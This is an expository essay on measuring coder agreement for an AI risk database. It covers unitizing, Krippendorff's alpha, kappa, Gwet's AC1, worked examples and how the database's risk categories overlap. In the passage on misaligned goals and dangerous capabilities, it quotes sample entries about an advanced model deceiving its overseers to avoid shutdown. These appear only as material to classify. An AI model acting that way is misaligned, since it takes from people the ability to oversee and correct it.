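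Now suppose that Ben also marks the medical advice. He and Ana have then noticed all the same dangers, and they differ only on whether the privacy problems are one risk or two. Their agreement is better, but U gets worse, rising from 0 to 1 / 5 = 0.2, because Ben now has three units and Ana has two. Alpha improves to 1 - 2 / 4 = 0.5, since the observed disagreement is (3 + 3 + 0) / 3 = 2 and the expected disagreement is 72 / 18 = 4.

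A real test would need far more than one sentence, since a single unit can change alpha greatly here, and it would need a higher score. In Krippendorff's worked example, two observers mark nine units between them and reach an alpha of 0.515 before considering categories. Krippendorff says no standard would accept such a result.

Small differences in the text that coders highlight also lower alpha, though they matter little in a risk database. If Ana highlights "leak personal data" and Ben highlights "can leak personal data", they have found the same risk and would create the same row, but alpha counts the extra word as disagreement.

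The gamma measure, which Yann Mathet and colleagues introduced in 2015, first pairs Ana's units with Ben's in the way that makes the total mismatch as small as possible. Each unit without a partner adds a penalty to the total. Like alpha, gamma then compares the total with what chance would produce.

In the second version of the example, gamma would pair the two units on medical advice. It would also pair Ana's privacy unit with one of Ben's and leave Ben's other privacy unit unpaired. This suits a risk database fairly well, because the unpaired units are the rows that one extractor would create and the other would not. The researcher has to choose the size of the penalty, and that choice can change the score.

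Nobody can calculate these measures for the Repository as it stands, because they require two independent extractions of the same document and the Repository's extractors worked individually. Extractors would probably disagree little about documents that list risks in a table, and much more about documents that describe them in running prose.

Another approach is to standardise the units of text before coding starts, then improve the coding scheme until errors are acceptably rare. Campbell, Quincy and colleagues (2013) recommend this in *Coding In-depth Semistructured Interviews* and consider it especially useful when one knowledgeable person will do all the coding afterwards, which is close to how the Repository's team works. With fixed units, any disagreement in a test must come from the categories, though the test can't show whether the units were well chosen.

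Purely mechanical units are easy to reproduce, but they can split text that belongs together. Krippendorff gives the example of 30-second intervals of radio talk shows, which can separate a question from its answer. Jaworski and Sutton's units are also partly mechanical. Their program searches for AI terms and extracts two paragraphs on either side, so one passage can easily contain several risks.

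### What happens when a model names the risks freely

Jaworski and Sutton also tested what happens without a fixed set of categories. They took 100 passages that mentioned an AI risk and told the language model to make up its own labels. It returned usable answers for 96 of them, with 107 different labels, so some passages must have received more than one.

Many of the 107 labels were near-duplicates, such as "ai_fraud_exposure" and "genai_fraud_risk". Consolidating them by hand produced eight themes: regulation, cybersecurity and fraud, strategic competition, data governance, model ethics, reputational harm, effects on the workforce, and dependence on other companies. If these themes are the right comparison, counting each label as a distinct risk would have overstated the number of risks by a factor of about 13.

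"Cybersecurity and fraud" could reasonably be two themes, and a company trying to prevent fraud would need to know whether criminals were cloning voices or forging invoices. Someone else consolidating the same labels might have ended up with six themes or 20.

Jaworski and Sutton ran the test mainly to check their own taxonomy of ten risk categories. Six of the eight themes matched a category directly, the other two were close to existing categories, and nothing suggested that a category was missing. Four of the ten categories, including environmental impact and national security, didn't come up. The passages came from a validation set covering only 15 companies, so the test is decent evidence about common corporate risks but weak evidence about rare ones. It is much better evidence that free labels multiply quickly, which is why they consider such labels impractical for tracking risks over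 time.

### Whether to merge duplicates

The practical case for merging similar entries is strong. Slattery and colleagues suggest that regulators can use the Repository as a source of 1,725 specific examples of risk. About 75 of those examples are about compromised privacy, and a regulator who read them all would find the same few problems repeated. Merging would also give a more accurate count of the different risks in the literature.

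Two entries can each resemble a third without resembling each other. "Leaking personal data" resembles "violating privacy", which resembles "government surveillance". Someone who merges each similar pair therefore puts leaks and surveillance in the same group, although the team wanted to keep these two meanings of privacy apart.

Merging also requires the kind of interpretation that the Repository's extractors try to avoid, because someone has to write new wording for the merged entry. If someone wrongly merges two entries and doesn't keep the originals, later users can't discover the mistake.

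The right level of detail also depends on the user. A government minister may need only the seven domains. A bank's fraud team needs to separate voice cloning from phishing because it would use different safeguards for each. The best practical test for merging two entries is probably whether the same safeguards would deal with both, but a bank and a hospital would answer that differently.

Grouping duplicates therefore makes more sense than deleting them. The team could keep every row and add two columns, one that links each subcategory to its parent category and one that gives equivalent risks a shared number. Users could then count rows, groups or documents, and undo any grouping they disagreed with. The groups would still depend on judgement, so two people should form them separately, at least for a sample, and publish how often they agreed.

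## Why coders assign the same risk to different categories

Two coders can agree on how to divide a document into rows and still label the rows differently. One of them may have made a mistake, a rule in the codebook (the written definitions and decision rules) may be unclear, or the source text may support two readings. Each problem needs a different remedy, so it helps to identify which one caused the disagreement.

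The Repository's team encountered all three causes while testing an early draft of the Causal Taxonomy. Slattery and colleagues report that the draft listed "Unintentional" and "Unclear" side by side, and that the coders thought this could lead to errors. A coder who picks the wrong one of two similar words has made a slip, and would admit it if asked.

In the same draft, coders had to record the "Cause" of each risk. They had trouble deciding how much this covered, because a risk's timing and the intention behind it also seemed to be part of its cause. The problem was an unclear rule rather than coder error, so the coders suggested replacing "Cause" with "Actor", an early version of Entity.

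The draft also included the example "AI may have unfair bias against some groups", which the team used to illustrate risks that could be either intentional or unintentional. Another coder could reasonably object that the sentence gives no information about intention. A sharper definition of intention wouldn't settle the disagreement, because the sentence doesn't contain enough information to apply it.

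| Cause of disagreement | Training | A better codebook | A second coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | Helps a little | Helps if confusing labels caused it | Catches most slips |
| Unclear rule | May hide it | Removes it | Reveals it |
| Text with two readings | May hide it | Can only set a convention | Reveals it |

Training can hide gaps in the codebook because coders who practise together pick up unwritten habits. They then agree with each other, while an outsider who has only the codebook would not. A second coder helps most when they can't see the first coder's choices. Someone who checks an existing code will probably accept any defensible choice, and may not notice that another was equally defensible.

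A convention is a rule such as "if the text doesn't mention intention, choose Other". It makes the codes easier to repeat, but it doesn't reveal what the author thought.

### What a text says and what its author meant

Content analysts distinguish manifest content, the wording on the page, from latent content, the meaning behind it. The Repository's coders record manifest content, so they code the Entity as AI when a bias risk is worded "the model generates…".

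Suppose an entry reads "The model generates degrading stereotypes about immigrants," and the paper explains elsewhere that the developers caused this by training the model on carelessly chosen web pages. A coder who follows the sentence would choose AI for Entity and probably Post-deployment for Timing, because users see the stereotypes after release. A coder who follows the paper's argument would choose Human and Pre-deployment, because people selected the web pages before release. Both coders understand the paper in the same way, but they disagree on two of the three causal questions.

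Literal coding has an advantage here because the coder can work from the extracted passage and doesn't have to guess the intent of an author, or of 20 co-authors who may have disagreed with each other. Anyone coding the intended meaning must also decide how much of the document to read, and two coders who stop at different pages could reach different conclusions.

Even literal coding requires judgement. One of the team's examples of an unintentional risk is an AI system that develops biases because of incomplete training data. The AI system is the grammatical subject, but the stated cause is the training data, and the team's explanation of Entity lists "choosing poor training data" as a human action. A coder following the wording closely could justify either AI or Human. The codebook would need a further rule about whether Entity means the subject of the sentence or the earliest cause the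 text mentions.

The unfair discrimination subdomain shows how much the codes can differ from the documents' argument. In the 2026 version, about 71 percent of its entries have AI coded as the Entity, and 12 percent have Human. Yet the team begins its own summary of the subdomain with people's stereotypes, then explains that humans program AI systems, provide the training data and decide how to process it. Anyone who read only the summary would expect Human to be a common code.

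This matters in practice because Slattery and colleagues suggest that regulators use the Entity codes to design policies, with training requirements for risks that come from human decisions and technical standards for risks that come from the actions of AI systems. A regulator who followed this advice would rely mainly on technical standards to address discrimination, partly because of how researchers construct their sentences.

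The team could avoid this by adding a column for whoever the authors hold responsible, with "not stated" as an option. Coders would probably agree less often on that column than on the existing one, but it would be much closer to the question regulators are asking.

### Choosing between overlapping domains

Coders can also disagree when using the Domain Taxonomy, because its domains overlap but each entry goes only into the most relevant one. The published method doesn't define relevance, which could depend on the harm that results, the person who causes it or the part of the system that fails. The domains are based on different criteria. "Misinformation" is a kind of content, "Malicious actors and misuse" refers to the people responsible, and "AI system safety, failures and limitations" refers mostly to what goes wrong with the technology.

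If a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine and the user takes it, the case fits four subdomains in the team's detailed descriptions. Subdomain 1.2, on toxic content, includes hazardous advice. Subdomain 3.1, on false information, includes an example of misleading information about medical drugs. Subdomain 5.1, on overreliance, includes people who trust an AI system in a medical emergency. Subdomain 7.3 covers AI systems that perform badly, as this chatbot did. Two coders could name all four subdomains but rank them differently, and the spreadsheet would record a disagreement even though they nearly agree.

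Some of the overlap may come from the order in which the team worked. Alexander Saeri, one of the Repository's authors, coded the first 777 entries in batches of 100, 100 and 577. The team then wrote short definitions of the subdomains, and another author, Jess Graham, used the coded entries to write the longer descriptions. The definitions therefore partly describe how one person had already sorted the entries. This is a sensible way to build a taxonomy, but it can preserve a coder's inconsistencies. For example, the description of 4.1, on large-scale disinformation and surveillance, includes phishing messages in the cloned voice of a loved one, while the description of 4.3, on fraud, includes scammers who use AI to pose as a trusted contact, so a coder with an entry about cloned voices would find support for both.

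#### Disinformation made with AI

Coders are supposed to separate misinformation from misuse by intention. Subdomain 3.1 covers false information that AI systems produce inadvertently, while 4.1 covers people who use AI to deceive the public on a large scale. This rule is easy to apply to "Propagandists could use language models to write fake news", but hard to apply to "AI-generated fake news could undermine elections", which leaves out who made the fake news and why. One coder might infer a propagandist from the words "fake news" and choose 4.1. Another might infer nothing and choose 3.2, which covers pollution of the information ecosystem.

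Coders will often face this problem, since 30 percent of all entries are coded Other for Intent. In the published tables, about one in ten entries in subdomain 3.1 is coded Intentional, although its definition covers only inadvertent falsehoods. For each of these entries, either one of the codes is wrong or no subdomain fits well. The team could find such conflicts by filtering the spreadsheet, without hiring a second coder.

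#### Autonomous weapons

An early draft of the Domain Taxonomy gave lethal autonomous weapons their own subdomain under system safety. The final version puts them in subdomain 4.2, with cyberattacks and other weapons, because the team attributes these risks, in most cases, to deliberate decisions by the people who control the weapons. The team acknowledges that the weapons can also fail and cause unintended harm, so coders have to recognise the exceptions. The sentences below are invented.

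| Wording of the entry | Likely subdomain |
|---|---|
| "Terrorists could use armed drones to attack a crowd" | 4.2 weapons and mass harm |
| "An armed drone could mistake a school bus for a tank" | 7.3 unreliable performance |
| "States may rush to deploy armed drones before their rivals do" | 6.4 races between states |
| "Armed drones endanger civilians" | 4.2 by default |

Coders would probably agree on the terrorist example, but they could easily disagree about "Armed drones endanger civilians", which fits an attack and a malfunction equally well. The default code lets them agree, but it reflects the team's general view of autonomous weapons and doesn't show what the author feared. A reader who wants every entry on armed drones would do better to search the text than to rely on any one subdomain.

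#### Misaligned goals and dangerous capabilities

Subdomains 7.1 and 7.2 began as one subdomain, and the boundary between them is probably the hardest in the taxonomy. Subdomain 7.1 covers what AI systems do in pursuit of goals that conflict with human goals, and 7.2 covers the dangerous things they can do.

The distinction makes sense in principle, but the two definitions share much of their vocabulary, including deception, manipulation, situational awareness (a system's knowledge of its own circumstances, such as whether someone is testing it) and self-proliferation (a system spreading copies of itself). Few authors choose their wording with a taxonomy in mind, yet the category can depend on it. "An advanced model may deceive its overseers to avoid shutdown" belongs in 7.1 because it describes behaviour, while "An advanced model may be able to deceive its overseers" belongs in 7.2 because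 it describes a capability.

The split between 7.1 and 7.2 doesn't seem to have worked cleanly, judging by the causal codes. In 7.2, 90 percent of the entries have AI as their Entity and 70 percent are Intentional, compared with 74 and 52 percent in 7.1, which is supposed to hold the systems that pursue their own goals. If 7.2 contained only capabilities, one would expect many of its entries to name the humans who built them in, or to leave intention open. Many seem instead to describe systems that use their capabilities for a purpose, though someone would have to read them to be sure.

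Confusing 7.1 with 7.2 doesn't change the total for domain 7, but confusing misinformation with misuse moves an entry to another domain. In both cases, the team could write a priority rule, such as "if the text describes deliberate misuse by people, choose domain 4 before considering any other". Coders would agree more often, although the order of priority would be partly arbitrary. Allowing a second domain for each entry would lose less information. The two coders in the medical example could then both record false information and overreliance, and would differ only on which to put first.

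### When "Other" hides a disagreement

Forcing coders to choose one domain can make them appear to disagree more than they do, whereas the Causal Taxonomy's "Other" code can hide disagreement. Slattery and colleagues give the example of an AI system that might infringe people's privacy through the data it collects, how it processes the data or the conclusions it draws. They code Intent as Other because the infringement could be intentional or unintentional. A second coder might also choose Other, but because they think the author gave no indication of intent. The spreadsheet would then show agreement between two people who had read the passage differently.

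For Entity, the code can also mean that the risk comes from something other than people or AI, such as the aliens mentioned in one source document. In the first round of testing, the coders objected to a level called "Ambiguous" because it combined these risks with unclear texts. They suggested separate levels, but the final taxonomy combines the two again.

The loss of information is greatest for subdomain 5.2, on people losing control over their own decisions, where half of the entries have Other as their Entity. The source documents may attribute the risk both to the people who hand over decisions and to the systems that make them, which would be an interesting finding about shared responsibility. Or the documents may simply be vague about who or what is responsible.

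Slattery and colleagues notice that the causal codes are unusually mixed for this subdomain and a few others, including privacy and governance failure. They suggest that the literature on these risks may be more contested or less coherent, or that the risks may be more complex. Another possible explanation is that the coders applied the rules less consistently to these entries, which nobody can rule out while each entry has only one coder.

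Splitting "Other" into "both", "not stated" and "something else" would solve most of this. It would also lower the agreement score, because coders would have to choose between options they could previously lump together. That drop wouldn't be evidence that the coding had got worse.

### Coders change over time

A coder can also disagree with their own earlier decisions. In *Interrater Reliability in Systematic Review Methodology*, Belur, Tompson and colleagues (2021) tested agreement at three points during document screening for two systematic reviews. They found that coding behaviour differed between people and changed within the same person over time. They therefore recommend regularly testing reviewers against each other and against their own earlier decisions.

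Screening is simpler than assigning categories, because the reviewer mainly decides whether a document qualifies. Results from screening don't show how much coders would vary when choosing among 24 subdomains, but coders are unlikely to be more consistent at the harder task. *Inter-reviewer reliability of human literature reviewing* (2024) concludes that reviews still rarely report agreement between reviewers.

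This kind of drift could have occurred in the Repository, because its team coded the entries over more than a year and changed its procedure after the first version. The published share of coded entries with AI as their Entity fell from 51 percent in 2024 to 42 percent by 2026. If the team did not change the original codes, about 35 percent of the entries added since 2024 have AI as their Entity.

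The AI share of unfair discrimination entries fell from 82 to about 71 percent, which implies that AI is the Entity for only around half of those added since 2024. The newer documents may contain more about human misuse, but that can't explain a change within a single subdomain. Newer authors may write about bias differently, or the coders may have become more willing to look past the grammatical subject. The team could find out with little effort by having one person code a mix of entries from 2024 and 2025 with the existing codes hidden.

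### Whether coders should agree at all

Researchers who analyse texts are divided on whether disagreement between coders is a problem. Krippendorff and other content analysts require agreement, because if a procedure gives different results when someone else carries it out, a reader can't tell whether the results describe the texts or the coder. Krippendorff distinguishes three tests: whether one coder's results stay the same over time, whether different coders get the same results, and whether the coding matches an established standard.

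The psychologists Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke reject agreement between coders as a requirement for their own method, reflexive thematic analysis, in which a researcher develops themes through repeated, openly subjective reading. They regard the researcher's perspective as a resource. Two analysts with different backgrounds should notice different things in an interview, and making them agree could leave only what is obvious to both. Agreement might show only that one had trained the other to read the same way. Braun and Clarke recognise that other kinds of thematic analysis aim for reliable coding.

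Their argument has some force for AI risks. A coder who has studied discrimination law may recognise that a passage about "biased outputs" is about an employer's decisions, while three computer scientists might agree that it is about the model. Judging by agreement alone would favour the computer scientists, even if the coder with legal training had understood the passage better.

O'Connor and Joffe (2020) argue in *Intercoder Reliability in Qualitative Research* that testing agreement between coders can make a qualitative analysis more systematic and easier to communicate, though they acknowledge that some researchers consider such tests inappropriate or unnecessary for qualitative work. A team can benefit from comparing its codes even if it doesn't believe every text has one correct reading.

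McDonald, Schoenebeck and Forte (2019) give more specific advice in *Reliability and Inter-rater Reliability in Qualitative Research*. They examined papers from two conferences on how people use computers and found that only about one in nine of the qualitative papers reported a statistical measure of agreement. They consider such measures unsuitable when, for example, researchers are still developing their codes, there is only one researcher or the coding needs little interpretation. The measures are useful when a team needs several coders to be consistent, applies an existing codebook or wants to report quantitative results.

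While the Repository's authors were revising the taxonomies, disagreements helped them find bad categories, and a high agreement score would have meant little. They then applied the finished categories to hundreds of new entries and published percentages. At that stage, two of the conditions for measuring agreement clearly applied.

The exception for a single researcher is a poor fit for this database, even though one person now extracts and codes each new document. The exception makes sense for an ethnographer whose field notes nobody else can interpret. But anyone can read these published documents, and readers will expect another team to be able to reproduce a figure like "42 percent". The figure should also meet the usual standards for counts even though the team took its rule of recording risks as presented from grounded theory, an interpretive tradition in which many researchers don't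 measure agreement. Researchers who believe that the codes depend on the reader should stop publishing the percentages, or at least present them as one reader's summary.

McDonald and colleagues distinguish agreement that coders reach by discussing their differences from reliability, which requires them to apply the same codes independently, so discussion within a team cannot replace a test. *Inter-coder agreement in qualitative coding* warns that testing only the people who wrote the codebook can create an "illusion of rigor", because the resulting statistic shows only that the team's members can reproduce each other's decisions. A more useful test for a public database would involve outsiders who have read only the codebook. Slattery and colleagues themselves recommend future tests with coders from outside the authorship team.

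Interpretive researchers can also apply their methods mechanically. Many describe their own background and assumptions so that readers can take these into account, a practice called reflexivity. *Performing Rigor* (2026), which analysed 919 publications that cite the 2019 guidelines, argues that such statements risk becoming a procedure that displaces the interpretive work. If the Repository's coders described their backgrounds, readers would learn something about possible biases but not which of the 1,725 entries another person would code differently.

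### Keeping the disagreement

Some researchers who build datasets for training AI systems would keep the disagreements instead of trying to eliminate them. Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty argued in 2015 that it is a myth that every example has one correct label. When careful people label a sentence differently, the sentence may be ambiguous or the categories may be badly drawn, and a dataset that keeps only the majority's choice loses this information. Barbara Plank later proposed the term "human label variation" for differences that arise because more than one answer is reasonable.

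This view fits many of the boundary cases in the Repository. If five people coded "Armed drones endanger civilians" and three chose 4.2 while two chose 7.3, the split would describe the sentence fairly, and a single code of 4.2 would overstate the certainty. A database that keeps such splits can still publish percentages, for instance by dividing an entry between two subdomains or giving a range.

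The drawback is that mistakes can also look like differences in interpretation. If one of the five coders had meant to choose 4.2 but clicked 4.3, that choice would not be worth preserving as an alternative reading. Collecting several opinions on every entry would also take far more work than the present method, and five coders who share a background may all miss the same reading.

A reasonable compromise is to have two people code a sample independently and then ask each of them to explain every code on which they differ. They can correct slips. If their explanations show that they used different rules, the team should add the missing rule to the codebook and recode every entry it affects, including those outside the sample. If both coders can point to words in the text that support their choice, and no rule decides between them, the database should keep both codes. The team should save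 the original codes before the coders talk, because coders who have discussed their differences will agree more often than coders who have not.

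## How agreement between coders is measured

To measure agreement, researchers compare the codes that two people independently gave the same entries. The simplest measure is the share of identical codes, but coders sometimes agree by chance, so most researchers subtract an allowance for that. They disagree about how much to subtract, and for a rare category, two popular formulas can give scores of 0.31 and 0.96 for the same set of codes.

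### Stability, reproducibility and accuracy

Reliability can mean stability (one coder repeats their own earlier codes), reproducibility (different coders agree) or accuracy (the codes match a trusted standard). Krippendorff, in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, treats stability as the weakest evidence of the three. A coder can make the same mistake twice, and the codes will still match. A test of reproducibility detects both a coder's own inconsistency and differences between coders. Accuracy is stronger evidence still, but measuring it requires a set of correct codes, and a team that already had these for every entry would not need to code the entries. Most studies therefore measure reproducibility. The closest thing to a standard for the AI Risk Repository is the handful of worked examples in the team's article.

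Krippendorff says that coders should work independently and have qualifications common enough that other people could replace them, and that the sample must be large enough to include the full variety of the material.

### Two coders

Percent agreement is the percentage of entries that coders code the same way. James (2026) considers it a useful baseline in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures for language research. But percent agreement doesn't account for matches that occur by chance. If two coders each marked a random 90 percent of entries Post-deployment and the rest Pre-deployment without reading them, they would agree on about 82 percent (0.9² + 0.1²).

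Most of the alternatives share one formula:

coefficient = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A chance-corrected agreement coefficient is 1 when the coders agree on everything and 0 when they agree exactly as often as its model of chance predicts. These coefficients differ only in how they model chance.

Bennett's S, from 1954, assumes that a coder who guesses picks every category equally often, so chance agreement is 1 divided by the number of categories. A team can therefore raise its score by adding categories that nobody uses. If two coders use only two categories and agree on 60 percent of entries, S is 0.20 when the form lists just those two and 0.58 when it lists 24.

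Scott's pi, from 1955, takes the guessing rates from the codes themselves. It pools both coders' codes, works out the share p of each category, and treats guesses as random draws from that pool:

chance agreement for pi = p₁² + p₂² + …

Cohen's kappa, from 1960, keeps the coders separate. If one coder uses the categories in shares a₁, a₂ and so on, and the other in shares b₁, b₂ and so on, then:

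chance agreement for kappa = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …

Both measures suit two coders who have each given every entry exactly one code from an unordered set, which is how the Repository's taxonomies work. They give the same value when the two coders use each category as often as each other. Kappa is higher when the coders use the categories at different rates. In *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, Hayes and Krippendorff (2007) regard this as a serious fault.

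Suppose that Ana and Ben code the Entity of 100 entries as either AI or Human, and agree on 60. If each codes half the entries as AI, then Ana chooses AI and Ben chooses Human in 20 of the 40 disagreements, and the reverse is true in the other 20. Pi and kappa are both 0.20. Now suppose that Ana codes the grammatical subject while Ben codes the earliest cause and, as a result, Ana chooses AI and Ben chooses Human in all 40 disagreements. Ana then codes 70 entries as AI and Ben codes 30. Pi is still 0.20, but kappa rises to 0.31, even though the two coders are following different rules.

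Kappa allows for each coder's personal habits, which can make sense when a study is about two particular people, such as two doctors in one clinic. Pi is a better fit for a database, where the aim is to find out whether somebody else could take over the coding.

### More coders, missing codes and ordered categories

Fleiss's kappa, from 1971, extends Scott's pi to more than two coders, despite its name. For each entry, it takes the share of pairs of coders who agree. If m coders code an entry, and n₁, n₂ and so on of them choose each category, then:

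agreement on the entry = [n₁(n₁ − 1) + n₂(n₂ − 1) + …] / [m(m − 1)]

If three of five coders put "Armed drones endanger civilians" under weapons and two put it under unreliable performance, agreement on that entry is (3 × 2 + 2 × 1) / (5 × 4) = 0.40. Observed agreement is the average over all entries, and chance agreement is calculated from each category's share of all the codes pooled together, as in Scott's pi. Every entry needs the same number of codes.

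Krippendorff's alpha for categories, like his alpha for units, is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. Here, expected disagreement is how often two codes would differ if someone drew them at random from all the codes that the coders assigned. With two coders and unordered categories, alpha is almost the same as Scott's pi, and the small difference vanishes as the sample grows. (James equates it with Cohen's kappa, but that holds only approximately, and only when both coders use the categories equally often.)

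Alpha works with any number of coders and with missing codes, which helps when a large team divides up the entries. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives an example in which four observers judge 12 items but leave out seven of the 48 possible judgements. The calculation excludes one more judgement because no other observer judged that item. The remaining 40 judgements give an alpha of 0.743.

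When categories have an order, alpha can also count small disagreements as less serious than large ones. In Hayes and Krippendorff's main example, five observers read 40 newspaper articles about an election and rated the challenger's chances on a four-step scale from sure loser to likely winner. Most of the disagreements were by one step. Alpha was 0.76 when calculated with the order taken into account and 0.48 when the steps were treated as unrelated categories. Weighted kappa does something similar for two coders. None of the Repository's codes has an order, but a column for the severity of each risk would need weighted kappa or the version of alpha that accounts for order.

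### Gwet's AC1

The statistician Kilem Gwet objects that pi and kappa treat every code as if the coder might have assigned it at random. He proposed another coefficient, AC1, which *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (2008) presents as a more stable alternative. With k categories and pooled shares p₁, p₂ and so on:

chance agreement for AC1 = [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) + …] / (k − 1)

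AC1 is based on the idea that coders guess on only some entries, and that a lopsided set of codes is a sign that they rarely guessed. With two categories, its chance agreement is 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of either one. This equals 0.50 when the categories are equally common and approaches zero as one becomes rare, whereas chance agreement under pi and kappa rises from 0.50 towards 1. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* notes that AC1's allowance for chance can never exceed 0.5.

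AC1 works with two or more coders and with missing codes, and a weighted version called AC2 handles ordered categories.

### A rare category worked in full

Suppose that Ana and Ben now decide whether each of 100 entries belongs in one rare subdomain.

| | Ben: yes | Ben: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: yes | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Ana: no | 2 | 95 | 97 |
| Total | 3 | 97 | 100 |

They agree on 1 + 95 entries, or 96 percent. Each of them says yes to 3 percent, so for kappa:

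chance agreement = 0.03 × 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.97 = 0.9418

kappa = (0.96 − 0.9418) / (1 − 0.9418) = 0.0182 / 0.0582 = 0.31

For AC1:

chance agreement = 2 × 0.03 × 0.97 = 0.0582

AC1 = (0.96 − 0.0582) / (1 − 0.0582) = 0.9018 / 0.9418 = 0.96

In a category that covers half the entries, Ana and Ben both say yes to 48 and both say no to 48, and each says yes to two that the other says no to. They still agree on 96 percent, but chance agreement is 0.50 under both formulas, so both coefficients are 0.46 / 0.50 = 0.92.

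| Measure | Rare category | Balanced category |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 96% | 96% |
| Scott's pi and Cohen's kappa | 0.31 | 0.92 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.32 | 0.92 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.96 | 0.92 |

AC1 looks much too high for the rare category. Ana and Ben picked out five entries between them and agreed on only one. If they had picked three each and agreed on none, AC1 would still be 0.94, only 0.06 below its value for perfect agreement, while kappa would be −0.03.

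Menzner and Leidner (2026), in *Multi-Label Agreement*, found the same problem when they simulated coders who ignored the items and assigned each label at random with a 20 percent probability. A coefficient that uses Scott's model of chance averaged about zero, as it should for random labels, but AC1 averaged 0.53.

Kappa has a different weakness here, in that it depends on very few entries. If Ana and Ben each say yes three times, kappa can only be −0.03, 0.31, 0.66 or 1, depending on whether none, one, two or all three of their choices match. Changing one code can move kappa all or most of the way from one value to the next.

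Kappa can also be impossible to interpret. If one coder gives every entry the same code, kappa is zero however often the other coder agrees. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of AI harms that people describe on social media, reports a kappa of 0.000 for some checks in which one annotator did this. It relies instead on percent agreement and AC1 to conclude that reliability was strong. That conclusion is too strong for those checks, because they show that both annotators usually approved of the results, but not that the two would recognise the same errors.

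Kappa is undefined when both coders put every item in the same category, because the formula then divides zero by zero. *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.00 for one attribute, although the raters agreed on all 14 of the AI models they scored. With complete agreement, kappa is 1 if the scores vary across models and undefined if they don't, so the zero was probably a software default.

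### Why each category needs its own figure

Ana and Ben's table covers one subdomain, coded yes or no. A team should make the same table for each of the Repository's 24 subdomains, because readers can learn almost nothing about agreement on the small subdomains from a single coefficient for the whole taxonomy.

Menzner and Leidner show that, with pooled shares, the overall coefficient is an average of the coefficients for the separate categories, each weighted in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is the category's share of entries. A subdomain with 1 percent of entries therefore has about a ninth of the weight of one with 10 percent.

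Overall agreement can be high even when coders never agree on which entries belong in a rare category. If two coders each put 1 percent of entries under AI welfare and rights, but never the same ones, and agree on everything else, they agree on 98 percent of entries. Scott's pi for the whole taxonomy is also about 0.98, but the count for AI welfare is unreliable. The Repository has used this count, among others, to call subjects underexplored.

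For rare categories, it helps to publish the four numbers in the table, since anyone can calculate any coefficient from them. Menzner and Leidner also recommend looking at agreement on the presence and the absence of a category separately. Positive agreement counts only the yes codes:

positive agreement = 2 × both yes / (Ana's yes codes + Ben's yes codes)

For the rare subdomain, agreement on presence is 2 / 6, or 33 percent, and agreement on absence is 190 / 194, or 98 percent. These two figures make it fairly clear that the coders disagreed mainly about when the subdomain applies, which neither the raw agreement of 0.96 nor the chance-corrected agreement of 0.31 shows.

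### The dispute over which coefficient to trust

*High agreement but low Kappa* (Feinstein and Cicchetti, 1990) made a version of this argument in medicine and described two paradoxes. Kappa can be low when agreement is high, as in the rare subdomain. It can also go up when two raters use the categories in different proportions, as it did when Ana and Ben followed different rules for Entity.

Some researchers do not consider a low kappa with high agreement a paradox. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects into one or more (hierarchical) categories* (2023) presents Gwet's objection alongside a reply by Helena Kraemer and colleagues, who point out that high reliability is hard to achieve by any measure when the subjects are nearly all alike. On this view, a low kappa correctly reflects how little the sample shows about whether Ana and Ben can recognise the subdomain.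 Their 95 shared "no" codes are weak evidence that they can, because almost anybody would say no to most entries.

The argument is hard to settle with real texts because nobody knows how often the coders guessed. *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities* (Zhao, Feng and colleagues, 2022) instead used a task that had right answers. More than 300 people judged the lengths of bars on a screen. The researchers set the lengths so that raters would confuse only the two longest bars, which differed by one to eight pixels.

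If two people guess independently between two bars, they are as likely to agree on the wrong one as on the right one. Zhao and colleagues therefore estimated chance agreement by doubling the rate of agreement on the wrong bar, then subtracted it from percent agreement to get what they considered the true reliability.

The researchers assembled 384 rating sessions of 100 pairs each from 9,950 pairs of judgements. The sessions covered every combination of category count (two, four, six or eight), eight levels of difficulty and three levels of imbalance, from an even split to a 99-to-1 split. The researchers then compared seven coefficients with the true reliability, which averaged 0.56.

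| Coefficient | Average value | Variation in true reliability explained |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 0.69 | 84% |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.60 | 72% |
| Bennett's S | 0.56 | 69% |
| Perreault and Leigh's index (the square root of S) | 0.73 | 60% |
| Scott's pi, Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha | 0.24 | 31% |

The three most respected coefficients came last and behaved almost identically. As the split went from 50–50 to 99–1, they fell from about 0.37 to 0.04, while true reliability hardly changed. Chance agreement depended on difficulty, rising from 2 percent for the easiest bars to 38 percent for the hardest, but none of the formulas takes difficulty into account.

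This experiment is good evidence that pi, kappa and alpha can greatly overstate how much people guess. It doesn't show that a risk database should switch to percent agreement or AC1. Zhao and colleagues calculated true reliability from percent agreement, which favoured that measure. They also acknowledge that length judgements don't represent all tasks, and that their raters couldn't know in advance how the answers would be distributed.

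After a few hundred entries, a risk coder knows that AI welfare hardly ever comes up and that Post-deployment is common. When unsure, coders probably choose a familiar code rather than treating all the options as equally likely. Two unsure coders will then agree more often when a few codes cover most entries than when entries are spread evenly. Pi and alpha allow for roughly this behaviour.

The two sides also define reliability differently. For Zhao and colleagues, it is the share of agreement that isn't due to chance. For Hayes and Krippendorff, it is how well the codes distinguish one entry from another, so a coder who says no to every entry isn't reliable, even if a second coder always agrees. Anyone who wants to use or count the entries in a rare subdomain needs coders who can tell those entries from the rest. Alpha reported with the raw counts is better for that purpose than AC1 alone,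 which is a poor choice.

Menzner and Leidner advise teams to choose an agreement coefficient before seeing the results, because the coefficients measure different things and a team that calculates all of them could otherwise report the one that looks best.

### Where the thresholds come from

Many researchers judge whether a coefficient is good enough by using a scale that J. Richard Landis and Gary Koch published in 1977. On this scale, agreement is slight up to 0.20, fair from 0.21 to 0.40, moderate from 0.41 to 0.60, substantial from 0.61 to 0.80 and almost perfect above that. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch acknowledged the divisions were arbitrary.

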